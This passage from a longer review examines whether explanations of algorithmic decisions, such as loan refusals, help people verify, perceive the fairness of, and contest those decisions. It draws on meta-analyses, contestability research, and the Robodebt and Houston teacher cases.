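If explanations help only when they make a decision easier to verify, a loan officer can't gain much from a list of the factors behind a predicted default, because nobody can verify today that an applicant will fail to repay next year. But the officer can verify the inputs. Comparing "18 months of credit history" with an old loan statement takes a minute, while reassessing the whole file might take half an hour. Explanations should therefore be more useful for finding wrong data than for finding wrong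 predictions.

### The average effect across studies

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles on classification tasks. People who had AI with explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people who had no help (4,589 participants), but only 0.09 better than people who had AI without explanations (7,706 participants). Most of the benefit therefore comes from the model's answer. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.52 moves an average participant from the 50th percentile to about the 70th, and a gain of 0.09 to about the 54th.

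| AI with explanations compared with AI alone | Average gain, in standard deviations | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.09 | Yes |
| Studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | No |
| Studies with some risk of bias | 0.11 | Yes |
| Studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 | Yes |
| Feature attributions | 0.11 | Yes |
| Similar examples | 0.07 | No |
| Counterfactuals | −0.02 | No |

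The studies with the weakest methods reported the largest gains, so the true average may be even smaller than 0.09. The differences between types of explanation could be due to chance. Counterfactuals had the worst results, but these experiments tested whether explanations help someone classify a case, while counterfactuals are mainly meant to help the person affected by a decision get a different result.

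A small average can hide large differences between tasks. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which people predicted incomes from tables of data and occupations from short biographies. Of the explanations they were shown, only similar examples improved their overall performance on either task. This is compatible with Haag's margin of error for examples, which runs from −0.14 to 0.27. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) also describes the effects of explanations as varied, and notes that users' impressions can contradict their actual performance.

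In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) suspected that experiments give people too little chance to learn, and re-analyzed 74 studies of people working with AI. The typical study had a single session of about 30 cases and never told participants whether their answers were right. When people got explanations without this feedback, they and the AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When people got both, the pair did 0.30 better, though the interval, from −0.18 to 0.48, includes zero.

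These figures come from a stricter comparison than Haag's. A result of −0.31 doesn't mean that explanations made people worse, because they may have done better than they would have with the AI's answers but no explanations. Only ten of the studies gave feedback and none assigned it at random, so other differences between the tasks could explain the pattern. Bansal and colleagues told people whether they were right after every review, and explanations still added nothing. But the idea is plausible, and it would be a problem for lenders, because a loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays and never learns whether the applicants the lender refused would have repaid.

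### Feeling fairly treated

The experiments on fairness mostly measure how people feel about a decision. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns and colleagues (2018) showed people fictional cases in which a computer had, for example, refused someone a loan or a promotion, or frozen their bank account. The explanations came in four forms:

- how much each input counted for or against the person
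- how much each input would have had to differ to change the result
- a similar case from the past
- statistics about people of the same age, gender, income or occupation

In the larger of two online experiments, 325 people each saw 12 cases with only one form of explanation, or none. The form mostly made no significant difference to how fair or deserved they thought the decisions were. In the second experiment, 65 people compared all four forms for the same loan or insurance decision, and the form did make a difference. The similar case did worst, most consistently when compared with the statement of what would have had to differ for another outcome.

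In one scenario, an insurer denies a driver its cheapest rate and tells her about a customer with a similar record who had an accident the following year. One of 19 people interviewed objected that a lender should look at someone's ability to repay, "not characteristics of others who couldn't pay back the loan".

That objection may be sound. A credit model does judge people by what others did, which the story about Claire makes obvious and a counterfactual hides. A lender that picked the form of explanation its customers found fairest would probably choose counterfactuals, giving customers less reason to question the method. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, similar examples helped the people making the predictions most, so loan officers could benefit from the form of explanation that applicants like least.

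*Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and colleagues, 2019) also compared four kinds of explanation, with more than 160 crowd workers. Some kinds made the algorithm seem less fair, while others made people more confident that it was fair. How well each kind exposed a fairness problem depended on whether the problem affected the whole model or only particular cases. In the loan example, the full rule would reveal that the lender counts debt double for everyone with a short credit history, which may hurt recent immigrants. Comparing two nearly identical applicants would better show that one of them got the wrong result. People's existing views about algorithms also affected their reactions, so the same letter could reassure one applicant and anger another.

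### Being able to see unfairness

Applicants who feel fairly or unfairly treated by a model can be wrong about whether it is biased. To test whether explanations help people judge this more accurately, researchers need cases in which they already know whether the model is biased.

In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2024), participants guessed people's occupations from short biographies. They saw an AI's recommendation and an explanation that highlighted the words it had relied on. When those words were about gender, participants suspected bias. They were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI than when the words were relevant to the job, according to Gallaga's University of Texas article *When Should Humans Override AI?* But those overrides were no more accurate.

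When the highlighted words seemed relevant to the job, participants relied on the AI in a way that reinforced stereotypical errors, such as taking a female surgeon for a nurse. The explanations therefore changed how fair the AI seemed, and people acted on that impression, but Schoeffer and colleagues found that it didn't help them tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

Explanations may not help people recognize discrimination. The word "she" in an explanation suggests that gender had some influence, but the reader can't tell whether the answer would have been different without it. A model can also discriminate through details that look relevant. A loan officer who sees "postcode" on a list of factors may overrule justified refusals along with unjustified ones, but may not suspect "length of credit history", even if that factor does more harm to immigrants.

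Explanations can still help a lender notice possible bias. If loan officers report that gender keeps appearing among the factors in the explanations, the lender has a reason to investigate the model. But it would be a mistake to expect each officer to correct the bias one case at a time.

### From crowd workers to nurses and loan applicants

Experiments with crowd workers are good at isolating causes, because researchers can assign explanations at random and know the right answers. If explanations make people accept more mistakes in a task about beer, a hospital has reason to check for the same effect in its doctors, though it can't assume the effect will be as large. Doctors should check more than crowd workers because they know far more about their task and have more to lose. The effect of bonuses in the maze experiment also suggests that higher stakes lead to more checking. But doctors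 have less time, which should reduce how much they check.

Studies with professionals have had mixed results. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, asked nurses and shift planners to work on a schedule for a ward with fictitious staff. The system suggested shift changes and gave brief reasons, such as a reduction in overstaffing. Participants liked the explanations, but the explanations had no significant effect on how often they accepted the advice or how confident they felt. Whether that is good depends on the quality of the advice, because an explanation should not make bad advice more acceptable. Participants also often misread the uncertainty ranges on the system's forecasts. Showing a model's confidence worked as well as an explanation for Bansal and colleagues' crowd workers, but this can work only if people understand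 what they are shown.

Explanations may also help experts decide which tasks to delegate to an AI. In two experiments reported in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, experts made predictions in their own field, with money at stake, and could delegate any of them to an AI. Those who first received an explanation of how the AI generally worked became better at judging their own ability, so they delegated more often and more effectively. A lender could try teaching its loan officers how the model works before they start, instead of adding reasons to every recommendation.

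Evidence from people affected by the decisions is rare. Rollwagen and colleagues describe an earlier system that a hospital used to schedule 156 nurses, with explanations based on Shapley values. Scheduling took much less time and produced fewer errors, and nurses who engaged more with the explanations were more satisfied. But the improvement may have come from the schedules themselves rather than the explanations, and satisfied nurses may have been more willing to read explanations.

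Loan applicants are even rarer in these studies. A quarter of the participants in Binns and colleagues' larger experiment had applied for a loan at some time, but they rated decisions about fictional strangers. Binns and colleagues acknowledge that participants faced no consequences and could not appeal. The students in Kizilcec's experiment had their own grades at stake, but Kizilcec measured their trust, not whether they found mistakes.

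*Beyond Proxy Metrics* examines whether AI models could replace human participants, which would make it cheaper to weed out poor explanations early. On the task with biographies, however, the models were so accurate without explanations that explanations could do little to improve their answers. An AI model also has no credit history, so its responses can't show whether a real applicant would notice a year missing from hers.

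A lender could test whether more detailed explanations help refused applicants by randomly sending each applicant one of two letters. One would give only the main reason, and the other would add the applicant's data and what would have changed the result. The lender would then compare how many people in each group got a mistake corrected. Suppose 3% of refusals rest on mistakes, and applicants get 10% of these corrected after the short letter and 30% after the longer one. Corrections would then occur in 0.3% of the short-letter group and 0.9% of the long-letter group. The lender would need about 2,600 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, which is feasible for a large bank but not for a typical university experiment.

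## Does an explanation let someone challenge a decision?

An applicant who finds a mistake in the lender's letter still has to get someone to correct it. Suppose the letter says that her debt of 12,000 euros and her short credit history gave her a score of 12. This accurately explains why the lender refused her a loan, but it doesn't show whether the refusal was correct. She repaid 4,000 euros last month, and the lender's file is out of date. With a debt of 8,000 euros her score is 20, so she should have got the loan.

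To get the loan, she needs evidence of the repayment, a forum (someone with the authority to reopen her case) and a remedy, which here means running the model again with the right figure. If the lender updates its file but lets the refusal stand, it has accepted her evidence without giving her a remedy.

She would find the decision harder to challenge if the figures are right but she thinks the rule of doubling people's debts is unreasonable. Her bank statements can't show that it is unreasonable, and the lender holds the default records that might. The loan officer who answers the phone can't change the rule. If she is right, a fair remedy would also have to cover everyone else the lender refused because of the rule.

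### A right to test the model

Contestability is the practical ability to challenge a decision and have it corrected. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, lists five ways it can fail. People may not know the reason for a decision, or may know it but be unable to check it. They may have evidence but nowhere to take it, or face reviewers who follow no clear standards. Or they may win and find that nothing changes. Stewart argues that research and regulation have concentrated on telling people the reason and neglected the other four problems.

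Stewart's main proposal is a right to test the system. Someone who has been turned down could ask for access within 30 days and run up to 50 altered versions of their application. For each one, they would see the score, how uncertain it is and how it ranks, but not the model's workings or training data. The organisation would have to provide the version of the model that made the decision. If it hadn't kept that model, the presumption would favour the person challenging the decision.

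In Stewart's example, Maria, who is 58, scores 0.42 in an automated job screening that requires 0.60. When she changes only her graduation year, from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. This doesn't get her the job, but it gives her grounds for an appeal in which the employer must explain why the year should matter.

The organisation chooses which changes to mention in a counterfactual explanation. Stewart's right would let the applicant enter her true debt and see the refusal turn into an approval. Her tests could also confirm that the model doubles debt for people with short histories, but they couldn't show whether it should do so.

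Testing takes skill. Stewart's precedent is American fair housing law, under which testers submit paired applications to detect discrimination. Trained professionals do most of that work rather than tenants, so Stewart wants a standard set of tests that runs on request, and publicly funded help. A company could also make the test version behave better than the live one, so regulators would need to make unannounced checks.

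Stewart examined 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions to find out where challenges fail. Of these, 120 had ended. People who obtained some evidence about the system won 101 of 109 cases, and those who obtained none won 1 of 11. The quality of the explanation seemed to make no difference. Among people with evidence, 94% of those who received a detailed explanation won, as did 94% of those who received none. All four people who had a detailed explanation but no evidence lost.

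These figures are less decisive than they look. Stewart acknowledges that plaintiffs with strong cases may be more likely both to obtain evidence and to win. A single researcher classified all the cases and counted a borderline case as having evidence if the plaintiffs could make a specific, testable claim, which is easier for plaintiffs who are right. The totals also differ between tables, and the case list records no evidence in three cases that the text describes as lost despite evidence.

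Stewart also says that the plaintiffs in six lawsuits against online platforms had full evidence and still lost, because American law shields platforms from liability for what users post. But the courts dismissed at least two of these cases, *Gonzalez v. Google* and *Force v. Facebook*, before the plaintiffs could demand internal documents. Stewart's general point still holds, because evidence doesn't help someone whose complaint the law doesn't recognise.

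### What should overturn a decision?

In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) ask what evidence should change a decision-maker's mind, judged by the decision-maker's own standards. They distinguish contesting a decision from recourse, which means changing one's circumstances to get a better result. An applicant who waits six months for a better result treats the refusal as correct, while one who contests it claims it was wrong.

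A refusal can be wrong because the applicant would have repaid, or because the lender's own policy, applied to the correct facts, was to lend to her. Let Y be 1 if she would repay and 0 if she wouldn't, and let p(x) be the true probability that she would, given the correct facts x about her. The lender accepts some risk, so its policy is to lend when p(x) is above a threshold τ, say 0.9.

- The refusal is *normatively contestable* if Y = 1, because the lender wants to lend to people who repay.
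- It is *epistemically contestable* if p(x) is above τ and the lender refused anyway, because it had the wrong facts or its model estimated the probability badly.

If p(x) is 0.85 and the applicant would in fact have repaid, the refusal is contestable in the normative sense only.

Nobody can observe whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so she needs indirect evidence that the refusal was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that three common kinds of explanation, including counterfactuals and LIME, can't supply enough of it, even when combined with sound common sense. Under the lender's rule, an applicant with an income of 36 and a debt of 12 scores 12 with a history of 23 months and 24 with a history of 24 months. One month can hardly matter that much, so the lender is probably wrong about one of these people. But the mistake could be either the refusal at 23 months or the approval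 at 24, and the jump is even weaker evidence about someone with 18 months. The explanation reveals a probable error near her case but doesn't give a reason to reverse her refusal.

They accept three other kinds of evidence. One is an error in her data. If she proves the true figure and the lender's model would approve her with it, the lender can't defend the refusal without doubting its model. She therefore needs to see her data and run the model with corrected values. Freiesleben and colleagues think EU law arguably already entitles her to do both.

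A loan applicant can also challenge a decision with evidence the model never considered, such as three years of rent receipts. A decision-maker who uses information as well as possible makes no more mistakes on average with extra information, and usually makes fewer. But the lender has no model for how much rent receipts should count, so the applicant has to persuade a person.

The third is disagreement between equally good models. Suppose the lender trains ten models in the same way, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random starting point, and seven refuse her while three approve. At least three models are wrong about her whichever decision is correct, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. In general, this minimum is the smaller of the two shares. The disagreement is a good reason for someone to read her file, but a weaker one for reversing the refusal,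 since most of the models refuse her. If all ten refuse her, the minimum is zero, although they may all have learned the same mistake from the same records.

This approach assumes that the lender wants to get its decisions right, but Freiesleben and colleagues admit that many decision-makers have other interests. They also set aside ethical objections. If people with short histories do default more often, the doubling of debt could pass their test even if it hurts recent immigrants most.

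### Asking for the reasons behind the rule

To object on ethical grounds, the applicant has to know why the lender thinks its rule is right. Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that descriptions of how a system works don't meet this need. They want organisations to state the norms and values behind a system, give arguments from several sides, invite disagreement and adapt all this to the people affected. Knowing a system's purpose can also help someone decide whether to ask for a review or go to court.

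Their example is a system that Austria's employment agency planned to use to rate jobseekers' chances of finding work, until its deployment was stopped in 2020. One information sheet would give jobseekers arguments for and against the claim that a wrong rating could harm them. Another would list the agency's ethical principles. Kolářová and Schmude suggest that a third could describe whether the system meets those principles. This sheet would probably be the most useful, because an agency can list admirable principles for almost any system. They also expect justifications to make unfavourable decisions easier to accept. That is welcome if the decision was right, but a persuasive justification could equally lead someone to drop a good complaint. They wrote a position paper, so they don't test which happens more often.

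Courts already provide much of what the loan applicant may lack, including a judge who must hear both sides, legal standards and usually an appeal. When a judge relies on AI, an explanation is therefore more likely to be the one thing a litigant still needs to challenge the decision. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) discusses a pilot system called ADELE, which helps Italian and Bulgarian judges predict case outcomes but gives only a general explanation of how it works. A litigant could use that explanation to argue that the system is unreliable, but not to show that it misread her case.

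Metikoš and van Domselaar therefore favour faithful explanations of the specific output, since a litigant might otherwise waste her hearing attacking a factor that played no part in it. Under some theories of justice, the point of a hearing is to respect people as rational agents. A judge's stated reasons may then be enough, because nobody can inspect a human judge's real motives either. Metikoš and van Domselaar reply that people could then feel heard while the error goes uncorrected, and that one faulty system can affect many cases. They would sometimes accept a less accurate system in return for faithful explanations, partly because litigants who understand the system may catch its mistakes. It is unclear whether litigants would catch enough to make up for the lost accuracy, especially as many lack the money, time and expertise to try.

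### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, spread people's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. If the average was higher than what someone had reported for a fortnight, the person had to show they hadn't under-reported, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). If they couldn't, the government demanded money back. A seasonal worker who earned 1,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, and truthfully reported no income while on benefits, would therefore appear to have earned 500 dollars every fortnight.

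An explanation of her own case could have been accurate and still misled her. If a letter had said "you reported no income, but our calculation shows 500 dollars", she might have concluded that she had filled in a form wrongly years before. The real letters gave even less information. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, they did not explain why or how a debt had arisen, and for some periods they had no phone number. Vredenburgh points out that people could spot the mistake once they knew the general method. Peter Whiteford, a professor at the Australian National University, warned about the mistake in 2017, and recalls in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* thinking that officials "can't possibly have done that".

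Exposing the error did not stop the scheme. Critics were publicly attacking the averaging by the end of 2016. Recipients could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which rejected averaging as a basis for debts in many decisions. The government still continued the scheme, as the federal judge Beach (2026) recounts in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017 and concluded that the scheme was consistent with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that a senior official intentionally misled that investigation.

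Later challenges disputed the method. In court submissions for one recipient, Victoria Legal Aid argued that a whole year's income was an irrelevant and arbitrary basis for deciding that someone owed money. In September 2019 the government's Solicitor-General advised that aspects of the averaging broke social security law, and the government soon abandoned the practice. By then it had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million.

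In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia then approved a class action settlement of 112 million dollars on top of refunds. The court observed that many recipients were ill-equipped to understand or challenge the debts. In June 2026, after a Royal Commission had uncovered new evidence, Beach approved a new settlement with 475 million dollars for compensation.

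### The Houston teachers

Anyone who knew how Robodebt worked could redo the division, but teachers in Houston, Texas, had no way to recalculate their scores. The school district used software from the company SAS to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and used these ratings when deciding whose contracts to end. SAS published a general account of the method but kept its equations and source code secret.

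In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge refused to throw out the teachers' claim that the district had denied them due process because they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. The same judge rejected their argument that using the scores at all was irrational. A defensible rule could therefore still be unfair to teachers if nobody could check how the district applied it.

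Even teachers who found an error might not have got it corrected. The district had warned that changing one teacher's data would mean paying to run the whole analysis again, which could alter everyone else's scores. The judge thought SAS could keep its secrets and that the proper remedy was to overturn the policy of relying on them. The district settled later that year, before trial, and agreed not to use such scores to dismiss teachers while the scores remained unverified.

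### When other safeguards do more

Publishing the general rule helps people challenge decisions more than individual explanations do when the rule itself is wrong, the rule is simple, and people can see that it gets facts about their own lives wrong. Robodebt met all three conditions, but some cases don't. An applicant whose file is out of date needs to see her own figures, and the Houston teachers needed the full calculation.

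Audits are more useful than explanations when the harm is visible only across many people, as discrimination often is. But an auditor who relies on what officials choose to disclose may clear an unlawful scheme, as the Ombudsman did.

Human review is best for unusual cases and overlooked evidence, if the reviewer can depart from the rule. Community Legal Centres Australia reports that the benefits agency refused to review Robodebts unless people supplied payslips or bank statements. The scheme went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so many people had presumably thrown theirs away.

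Collective action helps when each claim is too small to justify hiring a lawyer, or when a decision-maker loses individual cases but keeps applying the same rule. The average Robodebt was about 4,100 dollars. The class action's reasonable legal costs up to the 2021 settlement were 8.4 million dollars, or about 13 dollars for each of its roughly 648,000 members. But the class action began only in November 2019, more than four years after the first debts, and the court was still settling compensation in 2026.

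All of these safeguards except audits depend on someone suspecting that a decision was wrong. The legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, whom Metikoš and van Domselaar cite, say that contesting a decision without an explanation is a "meaningless endeavor". A lack of any explanation was the main obstacle in only 7% of Stewart's cases, but this can't disprove their claim because, as Stewart acknowledges, people who never learn the reason for a decision may never go to court.

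Robodebt recipients received a demand for repayment that they could compare with their own memories. Thousands still never challenged it because they trusted the government to get it right, according to The Canberra Times' *Robodebt defeat is great news for the quiet Australians*. A refused loan applicant has less information. If the lender's file wrongly shows a debt of 12,000 euros, she has no reason to look for proof that she owes 8,000 unless the lender tells her what the file shows.
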